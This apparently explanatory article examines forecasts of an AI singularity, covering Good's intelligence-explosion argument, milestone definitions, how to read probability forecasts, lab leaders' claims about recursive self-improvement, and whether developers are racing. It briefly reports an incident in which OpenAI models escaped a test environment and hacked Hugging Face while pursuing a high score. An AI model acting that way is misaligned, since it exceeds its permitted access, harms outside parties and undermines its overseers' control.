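# Forecasts of when AI could reach the singularity, and whether developers are racing toward it

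## What the singularity is and what a forecast of it predicts

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines drive technological change faster than people can predict or control it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world is now in the singularity, and Elon Musk posted the same thing around the same time, as Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained*. AI academics surveyed in 2023 expected even human-level AI to take decades. Their median forecast was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

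Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about where the technology is going, but much of the gap comes from definitions. The word "singularity" has at least three meanings, and forecasters who avoid the word often predict dates for quite different events. Most of them still rely on an argument from the 1960s.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good had the outline early. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. Later writers mostly quote the fuller version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which runs like this:

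1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good left an inference implicit between his third and fourth steps, and Chalmers (2010) supplies it in *The Singularity*. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is better at designing machines than people are, it can design a machine better than itself, and that more intelligent machine can repeat the step. This reasoning holds only if more intelligence always brings more skill at designing intelligence. Chalmers also initially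 assumes that intelligence is a single quantity by which any two systems can be compared.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers would not define the levels of AI it refers to. The published paper does define them. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, the next level is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and superintelligence exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The last definition still requires a scale for comparing differences in intelligence, and there is no agreed scale.

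If Good's reasoning works, each machine can build a better one. It doesn't follow that the improvements are large, or that each takes less time than the last. If every gain were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first one.

Current forecasts require less than Good did to start the loop. A machine that is bad at law or poetry could start it, provided it does AI research better than AI researchers do. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors with little or no human direction. It is an open question how much else the loop must include. The research group Forethought, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguishes three versions: one that runs on better software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology,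 and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The last has the longest delays because it requires building factories.

### Three meanings of one word

Chalmers recounts the separate history of the word "singularity." In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the modern term in 1983.

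In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes the singularity as the point beyond which we can't predict events, because minds greater than human ones drive them and "our models must be discarded". AI is one of four possible routes he lists. Computer networks might also "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent through their links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

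The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term for a smoother change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), a chapter in The Kurzweil Library, he describes a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly, and in which people merge with their machines. He bases his case on a general acceleration across all technology, and estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He says growth rates would "still be finite" even at the singularity.

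Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who shares Good's view, separated these meanings in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that their modest versions support one another but their strong versions conflict. Someone who extends a smooth curve of computer progress to 2099 claims to know what Vinge considers unknowable. They also assume that the curve keeps its shape after machines smarter than people take over the work, which Good's explosion rules out.

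These definitions give a forecast date different meanings. Good's explosion has a mechanism, so observers can check whether AI systems are designing better successors and whether the pace is increasing. For Vinge, the date is when the first greater-than-human mind appears, and he assumes that what follows can't be predicted. Kurzweil's version seems the hardest to date. He describes a "knee of the curve" beyond which exponential growth becomes explosive, but an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. Any date has to come from another milestone attached to the curve.

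Altman's remark is easiest to defend if "singularity" is used in what Chalmers calls the loose sense, ever faster change with unpredictable consequences, but the remark is then nearly untestable. It would be a very strong claim if it were about Good's loop. Shivam reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider he doubts even Altman believes it.

### The milestones that forecasters date

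Careful forecasters tend to predict when AI will reach milestones on the way to a singularity. The most fine-grained definitions of these milestones come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder, and its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher. The organisation AI Impacts uses high-level machine intelligence as the milestone in its surveys of AI researchers.

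| Milestone | Test for reaching it | Whose definition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than do without AI for coding | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches humans across most cognitive work | Varies with the forecaster |
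| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI Impacts |
| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional | AI Futures Project |

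The order of the milestones is only roughly fixed. An automated coder can write the software for any experiment, but a superhuman AI researcher also needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the judgement to choose experiments worth running and to learn from them. How long AI would take to get from the first milestone to the second depends partly on how much taste it has when it reaches the first. Both definitions depend on a choice that no company is likely to face in that form, so outsiders would have to infer from indirect signs whether either milestone had been reached, and might well argue about it for months.

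AGI is the loosest term in the table. Shivam notes that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had in effect already arrived. HotNews.ro, in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), quotes Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI, who thinks the term made sense when AI systems only played chess and Go but has lost that meaning now that systems are fairly general.

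High-level machine intelligence is hard to place in the sequence because its definition covers physical work and price. A system could outthink every living physicist and still cost more than a human cleaner when cleaning a hotel room. Machines might therefore meet the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence before they count as high-level machine intelligence.

Suppose two researchers both expect an automated coder in 2029, a superhuman AI researcher in 2031, superintelligence in 2034, and high-level machine intelligence, with the robots it requires, in 2045. A journalist asks each of them when AI will overtake people. One says 2031, the other says 2045, and the article reports a fourteen-year split among experts, though their forecasts are the same. Real confusions can be wider. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other events that people may have in mind when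 they talk about timelines, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome and the point when everyone is dead.

Forecasters also estimate the time between milestones. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. That leaves a 40% chance of a longer wait, so even a confident forecast of when the automated coder will arrive leaves the date of superintelligence quite uncertain.

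To predict when AI will reach a milestone, forecasters need a measure of progress they can track over time, and many use compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, generally take a great deal of it. Researchers also find better algorithms, which get the same performance from less calculation, so forecasters multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If a company uses four times as much calculation to train its next model and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, effective compute has risen twelvefold. The AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and then works out when a leading company will have that much.

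The estimate of what is needed is the least certain part. The group first derived it from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. Of the two factors, a software-only version of Good's loop would act on algorithmic efficiency, because AI that does research makes the algorithms more efficient even if nobody builds another chip.

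### How to read a forecast

A forecast of this kind is a spread of probability over years. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An interval shows how wide the spread is, often by giving the dates at which the probability reaches 10% and 90%. In December 2025, Lifland's dates for the automated coder were mid-2027 for 10%, mid-2032 for 50% and 2085 for 90%. He has since moved his dates considerably earlier. In the December forecast, the 90% date is about ten times as far from the median as the 10% date, and a headline that gives only the year 2032 omits that difference.

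The same forecast can contain both an early date and a late one. In an invented example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, with a median arrival date at the end of 2035. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, the milestone arrives during 2027 in ten, between 2028 and 2035 in forty, between 2036 and 2050 in twenty-five, and later or never in the other twenty-five. "Expert sees one chance in ten by next year" and "expert expects it around 2035" are both fair headlines. If the forty futures are spread evenly over 2028 to 2035, each of those years gets five, so 2027, with ten, is the most likely single year even though the median is 2035.

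If 2027 passes without the milestone, ten futures drop out and ninety remain. The new median is the date by which the milestone has arrived in forty-five of those ninety. It arrives in forty of them by the end of 2035, so five more are needed. If the next twenty-five arrivals are spread evenly over fifteen years, those five take three years, and the median moves to the end of 2038. This happens without the forecaster changing any opinion about AI. The uneventful year doesn't refute the forecast either, since it had a 90% chance under that forecast.

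Forecasts also depend on conditions that people often omit when repeating them. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "likely" means 60%, that the chance of such a slowdown is 30%, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of arrival in 2027 to 10%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. thezvi, who disagrees with the group, puts the chance at somewhat under 50%, so omitting the condition can distort the number about as much as a real disagreement does. Chalmers similarly concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of inclination, or active prevention.

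A condition such as "given arrival before 2100" works differently, because it excludes every future in which the event comes later or never. If a panel gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2100, and a median arrival year of 2055 if it does, the unconditional probability of AGI by 2055 is half of 70%, or 35%, so the panel's unconditional median is well after 2055.

### The claim in four parts

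The claim that developers are racing toward the singularity, and could reach it within about a decade, combines four claims that can be true or false separately. One is that the companies are trying to build AI that develops its own successors, rather than mainly selling products and just talking about such AI. Their statements are evidence about their intentions, but how they use their money and staff is probably stronger evidence.

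A company could want such a system and still take its time, though Vinge thought competition would prevent this. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a compelling advantage that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first. He presented this as close to inevitable, but it is a prediction about how companies and governments behave, so their conduct can provide evidence for or against it.

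No one can test the claim about the date unless it includes a milestone, a probability and the conditions it depends on. For example, "within a decade" might be a reasonable forecast for the automated coder but far too early for machines that do every job more cheaply than people.

A date for the superhuman AI researcher gives a date for the singularity only if the loop would sustain itself once AI did the research. Even the forecasters who expect that milestone soonest have been unsure whether the loop would. In the AI Futures Project's simulations of December 2025, some runs went from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion died out and superintelligence was delayed until more compute became available.

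## What AI developers say they are building, and by when

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all said publicly that they mean to build AGI or superintelligence. Few of them name a year, and those who do are usually predicting something short of Good's loop. Since 2025, several have also said that self-improvement, or even the singularity itself, has already begun, but they mostly use those words to describe what their engineers do with AI today.

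### OpenAI

According to Jackson (2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*), OpenAI announced in January 2025 that developing superintelligence was its primary goal for the year. That June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the company was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". He opened the essay by claiming that "the takeoff has started". People in AI use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself (Fortune, 2025), so Altman's claim, taken literally, means that Good's loop was running.

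Later in the essay he takes most of this back. He describes people using AI tools to help them build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but says this isn't the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. The weaker claim was probably true in June 2025. But engineers have used computers to help design computers for decades, and few people consider that the start of the singularity.

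Altman gives few dates in the essay. He expected 2026 to bring systems that work out novel insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He gives no year for superintelligence, saying only that humanity is close to building it. He makes two predictions about the 2030s, and it is hard to imagine an outcome that contradicts both: the decade "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, but in other, still very important ways it will likely be wildly different from any earlier time.

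Altman's singularity resembles Kurzweil's smooth curve more than Vinge's wall. It happens "bit by bit", and people get used to each wonder before the next one comes. He also adds a physical loop to the software one. People would make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. This is close to the broadest of Forethought's three explosions, but Altman presents it as a hypothetical and gives no date.

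Altman has been more definite elsewhere. In a September 2024 essay he thought superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days", which Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, found "a bit lofty". If a few thousand means two or three thousand, that is between early 2030 and late 2032. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away, or roughly 2028. If he meant the same milestone both times, his estimate moved two to five years earlier in seventeen months. He may well have meant an easier one by "early" superintelligence, but without a definition there's no way to tell.

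OpenAI's most precise date is March 2028, its goal for having an automated AI researcher. According to Shivam, Altman described the milestone a little differently in June 2026, saying that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. AI that did a third of the research, on projects chosen by people, would fit that description but still be far from the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher.

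In an episode of the podcast Relentless released on 25 July 2026, Altman said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, but Altman offers no definition in the remarks it quotes. He says that this is the moment he and others used to talk about at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", and that it will be hugely positive for the world. Thirteen months earlier, he had written that humanity was past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, so his 2026 remark does not necessarily imply a new discovery.

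### Google

Google's leaders have described self-improvement in ways that are difficult to reconcile, but their aim is clear. In May 2025, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google fully intended Gemini, its main family of models, to be the first AGI, according to VentureBeat. Speaking alongside him, Demis Hassabis, who then ran the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said that AGI might still require one or two new breakthroughs, according to the transcript at The Singju Post.

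Brin counts an AI that can improve itself as AGI, though he grants that others also expect AGI to act in the physical world. Search Engine Journal quotes him as saying he is "deep into self-improvement game".

In May 2026, after Google's developer conference, Hassabis said that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". In a Semafor interview, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he explained that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were starting to become useful, coding was starting to work properly, and AI was speeding up some areas of science and mathematics. These observations are about 2026 products, and the metaphor doesn't indicate how far away the singularity is. Shivam notes that Hassabis also called the progress in agents a dress rehearsal, so he evidently didn't think the main event had begun.

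The term "recursive self-improvement" has also been stretched. In January 2026 Hassabis said in Davos that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training, and Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) treated this as recursive self-improvement. But a model could learn after training without helping to design its successor, or the reverse.

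In October 2026 Google made its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, generally available. Brin said in a company video that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement) and that researchers and the model now work together on the next version, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, which cites Business Insider. Later that month the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Brin's remarks. In the published interview, Kantrowitz's *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai confirmed that self-improvement was a critical contributor to Argon but added that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". He said Google has a set of loops in which agents and human researchers build models together.

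Brin and Pichai may be describing the same laboratory. If self-improvement is a continuum, as Pichai puts it, a company can have started along it and still be far from the end. Only the far end is Good's loop, but Pichai uses the same term for both ends. Earlier in the interview, he argues that Google needs frontier models because they will be better at developing their successors "in an era of recursive self-improvement".

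The Indian Express' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August 2026, when Hassabis became its chair. At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement were behind Google's faster releases and their performance gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He said that AGI remained the guiding ambition and that people would keep oversight of the process. He gave no date for AGI, and unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not say how much of the gain came from self-improvement.

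### Meta, Musk, Anthropic and Microsoft

When Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, he wrote in a memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and committed himself to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". A month later, he wrote in a public letter that it was "now in sight". As evidence, he said Meta had seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, but Jackson's account of the letter includes no example and no year. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* explained superintelligence as systems that do tasks as well as people or better, which is close to AGI. But Zuckerberg's own definition, as quoted in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, is AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", which is stricter than even the AI Futures Project's definition.

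Alexandr Wang, who leads those labs, posted on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year will matter greatly for the future. Unlike most people who make such statements, he gave an argument. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model did very well on a mathematics competition for high-school students. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI system, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Wang wrote that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than finding such a proof (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). He concluded that a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back, that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation"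 (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*), and that AI could soon automate its own research.

The proof was unverified when Wang wrote, according to Common Dreams. Outlook India describes the Riemann hypothesis as still unsolved and reports a narrower result, in which an unreleased version of Claude raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined that result, and it has a proof that software can verify. Even if the full proof holds up, Wang's inference assumes a single scale of difficulty on which AI research ranks below the Riemann hypothesis, much as Chalmers had to assume a single scale of intelligence. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but researchers have to run a new training method to find out whether it works, often on many expensive chips, and somebody has to judge which methods are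 worth running. Wang lists experimentation among the gaps, and it may be the one that determines how fast the loop runs.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has made the boldest claims and given the least support for them. By early January 2026 he was saying that we have entered the singularity, according to prinz's *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (2026). He posted the claim again on 22 July, three days before Altman's podcast came out, so the coverage that took this post as an endorsement of Altman was wrong. About a week later he gave the reason that AI is "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That isn't a sufficient test, because pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic. On 22 November, the day of Wang's post, Musk announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has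 arrived" and welcomed his readers to the singularity, as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* reported.

Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential". That phrase doesn't imply a date. But Anthropic says that Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. On most definitions that would be the start of Good's loop, though the company also says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

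Microsoft calls its aim "humanist superintelligence", a name that describes whom the technology should serve more than how capable it would be. According to a headline that Fortune ran in February 2026 beside an article by Lichtenberg (2026), *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Microsoft's AI chief expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. A headline is weak evidence of what someone said. Taken literally, this one implies top-expert-dominating AI by August 2027. Because AI research is white-collar work, Microsoft's AI chief would have expected AI to automate it about seven months before OpenAI's own target date.

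### Aims, predictions and new meanings

The table groups these statements by the speaker's purpose. For each statement, it lists the milestone that the wording supports, taking into account any explanation the speaker gave.

| Speaker | Date | Words | Milestone meant | Year given | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google | May 2025 | Gemini "will be the very first AGI" | AGI | None | Aim |
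| Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | "the takeoff has started" | People building AI faster with AI's help | Already begun | New meaning |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | "now in sight" | AI that surpasses people in every way | None | Aim and prediction |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early superintelligence in a couple of years | Undefined | About 2028 | Prediction |
| Microsoft's AI chief | February 2026 | "18 months" | Automation of all white-collar work | About August 2027 | Prediction |
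| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Agents that have begun to be useful | Already begun | New meaning |
| Altman | June 2026 | "significant fraction" | Part of OpenAI's research done by AI | March 2028 | Aim and prediction |
| Altman | July 2026 | "in the singularity" | Undefined | Now | New meaning |
| Musk, xAI | January and July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | AI superhuman at many things | Now | New meaning |
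| Brin | October 2026 | "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" | Researchers and model building the next model together | Already begun | New meaning |
| Pichai, Google | October 2026 | "pretty far from the end state of RSI" | AI that improves itself without researchers | None | Prediction |
| Wang, Meta | November 2026 | "Superintelligence is arriving" | AI far better than the best people in nearly every field | None | Prediction |

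The statements that something has already happened all use "singularity" in a weaker sense than Good's or leave it undefined. The statements that give a future year are about part of a company's research, white-collar work, or an undefined early superintelligence. None of these speakers has given a year for a singularity in Good's strict sense. A journalist who writes that AI's leaders expect the singularity by 2028 is combining the word from the first set of statements with a year from the second.

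### The researchers who disagreed

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's July remark, and Shivam relays their answers. Stuart Russell argued that if, by Altman's own timetable, AI will be doing only a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, it can't have taken over the work by July 2026. This seems decisive against the strict meaning but doesn't apply to the loose one. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville rejected the loose meaning: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

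The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less categorical. He compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where the traveller may be unable to tell when the crossing happens. If that is right, the ordinary feel of daily life in 2026 is no evidence against Altman's claim. Bostrom nonetheless saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work after training. Observers can check whether systems have this ability even if they can't tell when the crossing happens.

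Ajay Agrawal, of the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group made a similar point to Forbes, saying that a genuine singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. Neither condition appears in Good's argument. A machine with no wishes of its own could still design a better machine because its owners told it to, and the next machine could follow the same instruction. Agrawal's point matters more to who would be in control.

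Of the people Shivam cites from Business Insider, only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, sided with Altman. Barrat said that AI had already "slipped from our control", citing an incident OpenAI had disclosed days before the podcast, in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Fortune that the models had never stopped pursuing the goal their testers had set, which was a high score. Even if Barrat is right about control, the hack does not show that a model can build a better model.

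These are a few people whom reporters chose to call, so their four-to-one majority is not evidence of opinion across the field. Their arguments matter more, and Russell's is the strongest because its premise comes from Altman.

### How far to trust the insiders

Company leaders know things their critics don't, because they see models before release and watch their own staff use them. Pichai told Kantrowitz that working at the frontier gives Google an earlier look at emerging capabilities. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* adds that Google is a major investor in Anthropic. Company leaders are therefore worth listening to on what AI does in their laboratories now, or what the next model can do. But they probably learn these things only months before outsiders do. Nobody, inside a company or out, has seen whether each generation of self-improving AI would gain more than the last, or less.

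AI developers also have a financial interest in these forecasts. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference at Berkeley that recursive self-improvement is a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, according to *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. By the same account, current revenues don't support the investment. If so, a company that needs capital has a reason to say that self-improvement is near whether or not its leaders believe it, so these statements should shift outsiders' opinions only a little.

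Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) argues that many of Altman's statements seem more like "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. It reads his essay *The Gentle Singularity* as arguing that AI is all upside. That is unfair, because Altman also says in the essay that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Still, he never says how likely he thinks his forecasts are to be wrong, which a careful forecaster would do.

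Financial interest doesn't explain everything they say. Brin, Pichai and Kavukcuoglu all gain if investors believe in Google, yet Pichai played down self-improvement, which the other two emphasised. A statement against the speaker's interest normally deserves extra credit, and Pichai's deserves some, but he was answering a question about whether racing toward self-improvement is dangerous, and "pretty far" is also the reassuring answer. Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon supports him. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), DeepMind's staff found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend performance to more investment and computing power. That is hard to reconcile with the credit Kavukcuoglu gave to self-improvement six weeks later, unless much changed in between.

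Warnings such as Wang's might be more believable because they look like poor advertising. But they can also make a company's product seem powerful, since only a powerful product could be so dangerous, and the company gives up little by issuing them unless it also acts. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never says Meta will slow down or stop. The next day, however, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed a model for months and that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to put most of their computing power into serving customers.

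Less prominent employees often make bolder forecasts than their bosses. In October 2026 the consultancy Gladstone AI published interviews with researchers, including some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to twelve months, Hindustan Times reports, which means between January and October 2027. These researchers do the work that AI would take over, and they don't speak on earnings calls, though many may own shares in their employers. Their forecast is much earlier than OpenAI's goal and hard to reconcile with Pichai's "pretty far". They may have meant a lower threshold, closer to Brin's treadmill than to Pichai's end state.

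An insider's forecast is most useful when outsiders can later check it, so OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is much more useful than Altman's July 2026 announcement. OpenAI's own researchers will know it missed the goal if people are still designing most of the company's experiments that spring.

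## Whether the developers are racing: spending, rivalry and pauses

Developers are racing if each goes faster than it would choose to alone because it expects its rivals to keep going. A company that hurries because customers are waiting or its founders are impatient isn't racing in this sense. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because an impatient company may slow down once its own staff are frightened, while a racing company may carry on even if its staff are just as frightened.

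Speed is therefore poor evidence of a race. It is more useful to know what companies do, or say they would do, when a rival's position changes.

### Money and people

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The four companies evidently expect to need far more computing power, but it isn't clear from the totals how they will use it. They could use a data centre to train a model that does AI research or to answer customers' questions, and even a company with no rivals would build one if it had a long queue of customers. DeepMind's chief strategy officer has said that self-improvement is a key part of the case for this spending, but outsiders can't tell how large a part.

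Some smaller investments are more clearly aimed at AI that improves itself. Richard Socher's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving with several senior researchers to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research and apply its system first to its own AI designs. Axios reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

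These ventures are good evidence that capable people and their investors take Good's loop seriously as a business. But hundreds of millions of dollars is well under 1% of what the four large companies planned to spend in a year. Google is also giving Discovery Loop money and computing power, which is a little odd if they are rivals in a race, though Google may hope to share in the results.

### What companies say about their rivals

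In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That is close to the definition of a race, because the company could stop or continue in response to the same danger depending on how close its rivals were.

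In June, Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily than many, but argued that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms.

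According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said in a November essay that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that a pause in September had hurt its competitive position.

A company accused of recklessness has an obvious reason to blame its competitors, so these statements deserve some skepticism. In the prospectus it filed in October before listing its shares, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a very critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Prospectuses list almost every risk that lawyers can think of, but this warning is harder to dismiss because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to costly legal action.

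Anthropic also has its own reason to want to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company tries to start a "race to the top", in which its safety practices help it recruit staff and win customers, and other companies copy them. He says the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks it still amounts to racing to superintelligence and induces others to race too. Amodei grants that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, which weakens this reason for staying ahead.

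### Why a company might not slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Companies A and B compete for a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Going fast also makes accidents more likely, and an accident at either company hurts both, because customers and legislators turn against the whole industry. Suppose each company that goes fast costs A and B 20 each.

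| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 0, B earns 60 |
| **A goes fast** | A earns 60, B earns 0 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

A earns more by going fast whether B goes slowly (60 against 50) or fast (10 against 0). The same is true for B, so both go fast and earn 10 each, when they could have earned 50 each by going slowly. If A had the market to itself, it would go slowly, earning 100 instead of 80, so it speeds up only because of B.

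The result depends on the losses from accidents. Going fast wins A an extra 30 of the market whatever B does, so A goes fast as long as it expects to lose less than 30 from its own haste. If a bad accident persuades A that it would lose 35, A does better by going slowly, even if B keeps going fast. A company can therefore pause without any agreement once it is worried enough about the harm to itself.

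A penalty can have the same effect. With the accident cost at 20, going fast leaves A only 10 better off, so a fine of more than 10 would stop it if A were sure to be caught. If inspectors caught A only one time in four, the fine would have to exceed 40. This is one reason people who want to slow AI down put so much effort into verification.

The example leaves out that real companies make this choice repeatedly. A company that sees its rival slow down can slow down in return, and speed up again if the rival cheats. But a rival's products are much easier to see than its training runs.

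### Calls for a slower pace

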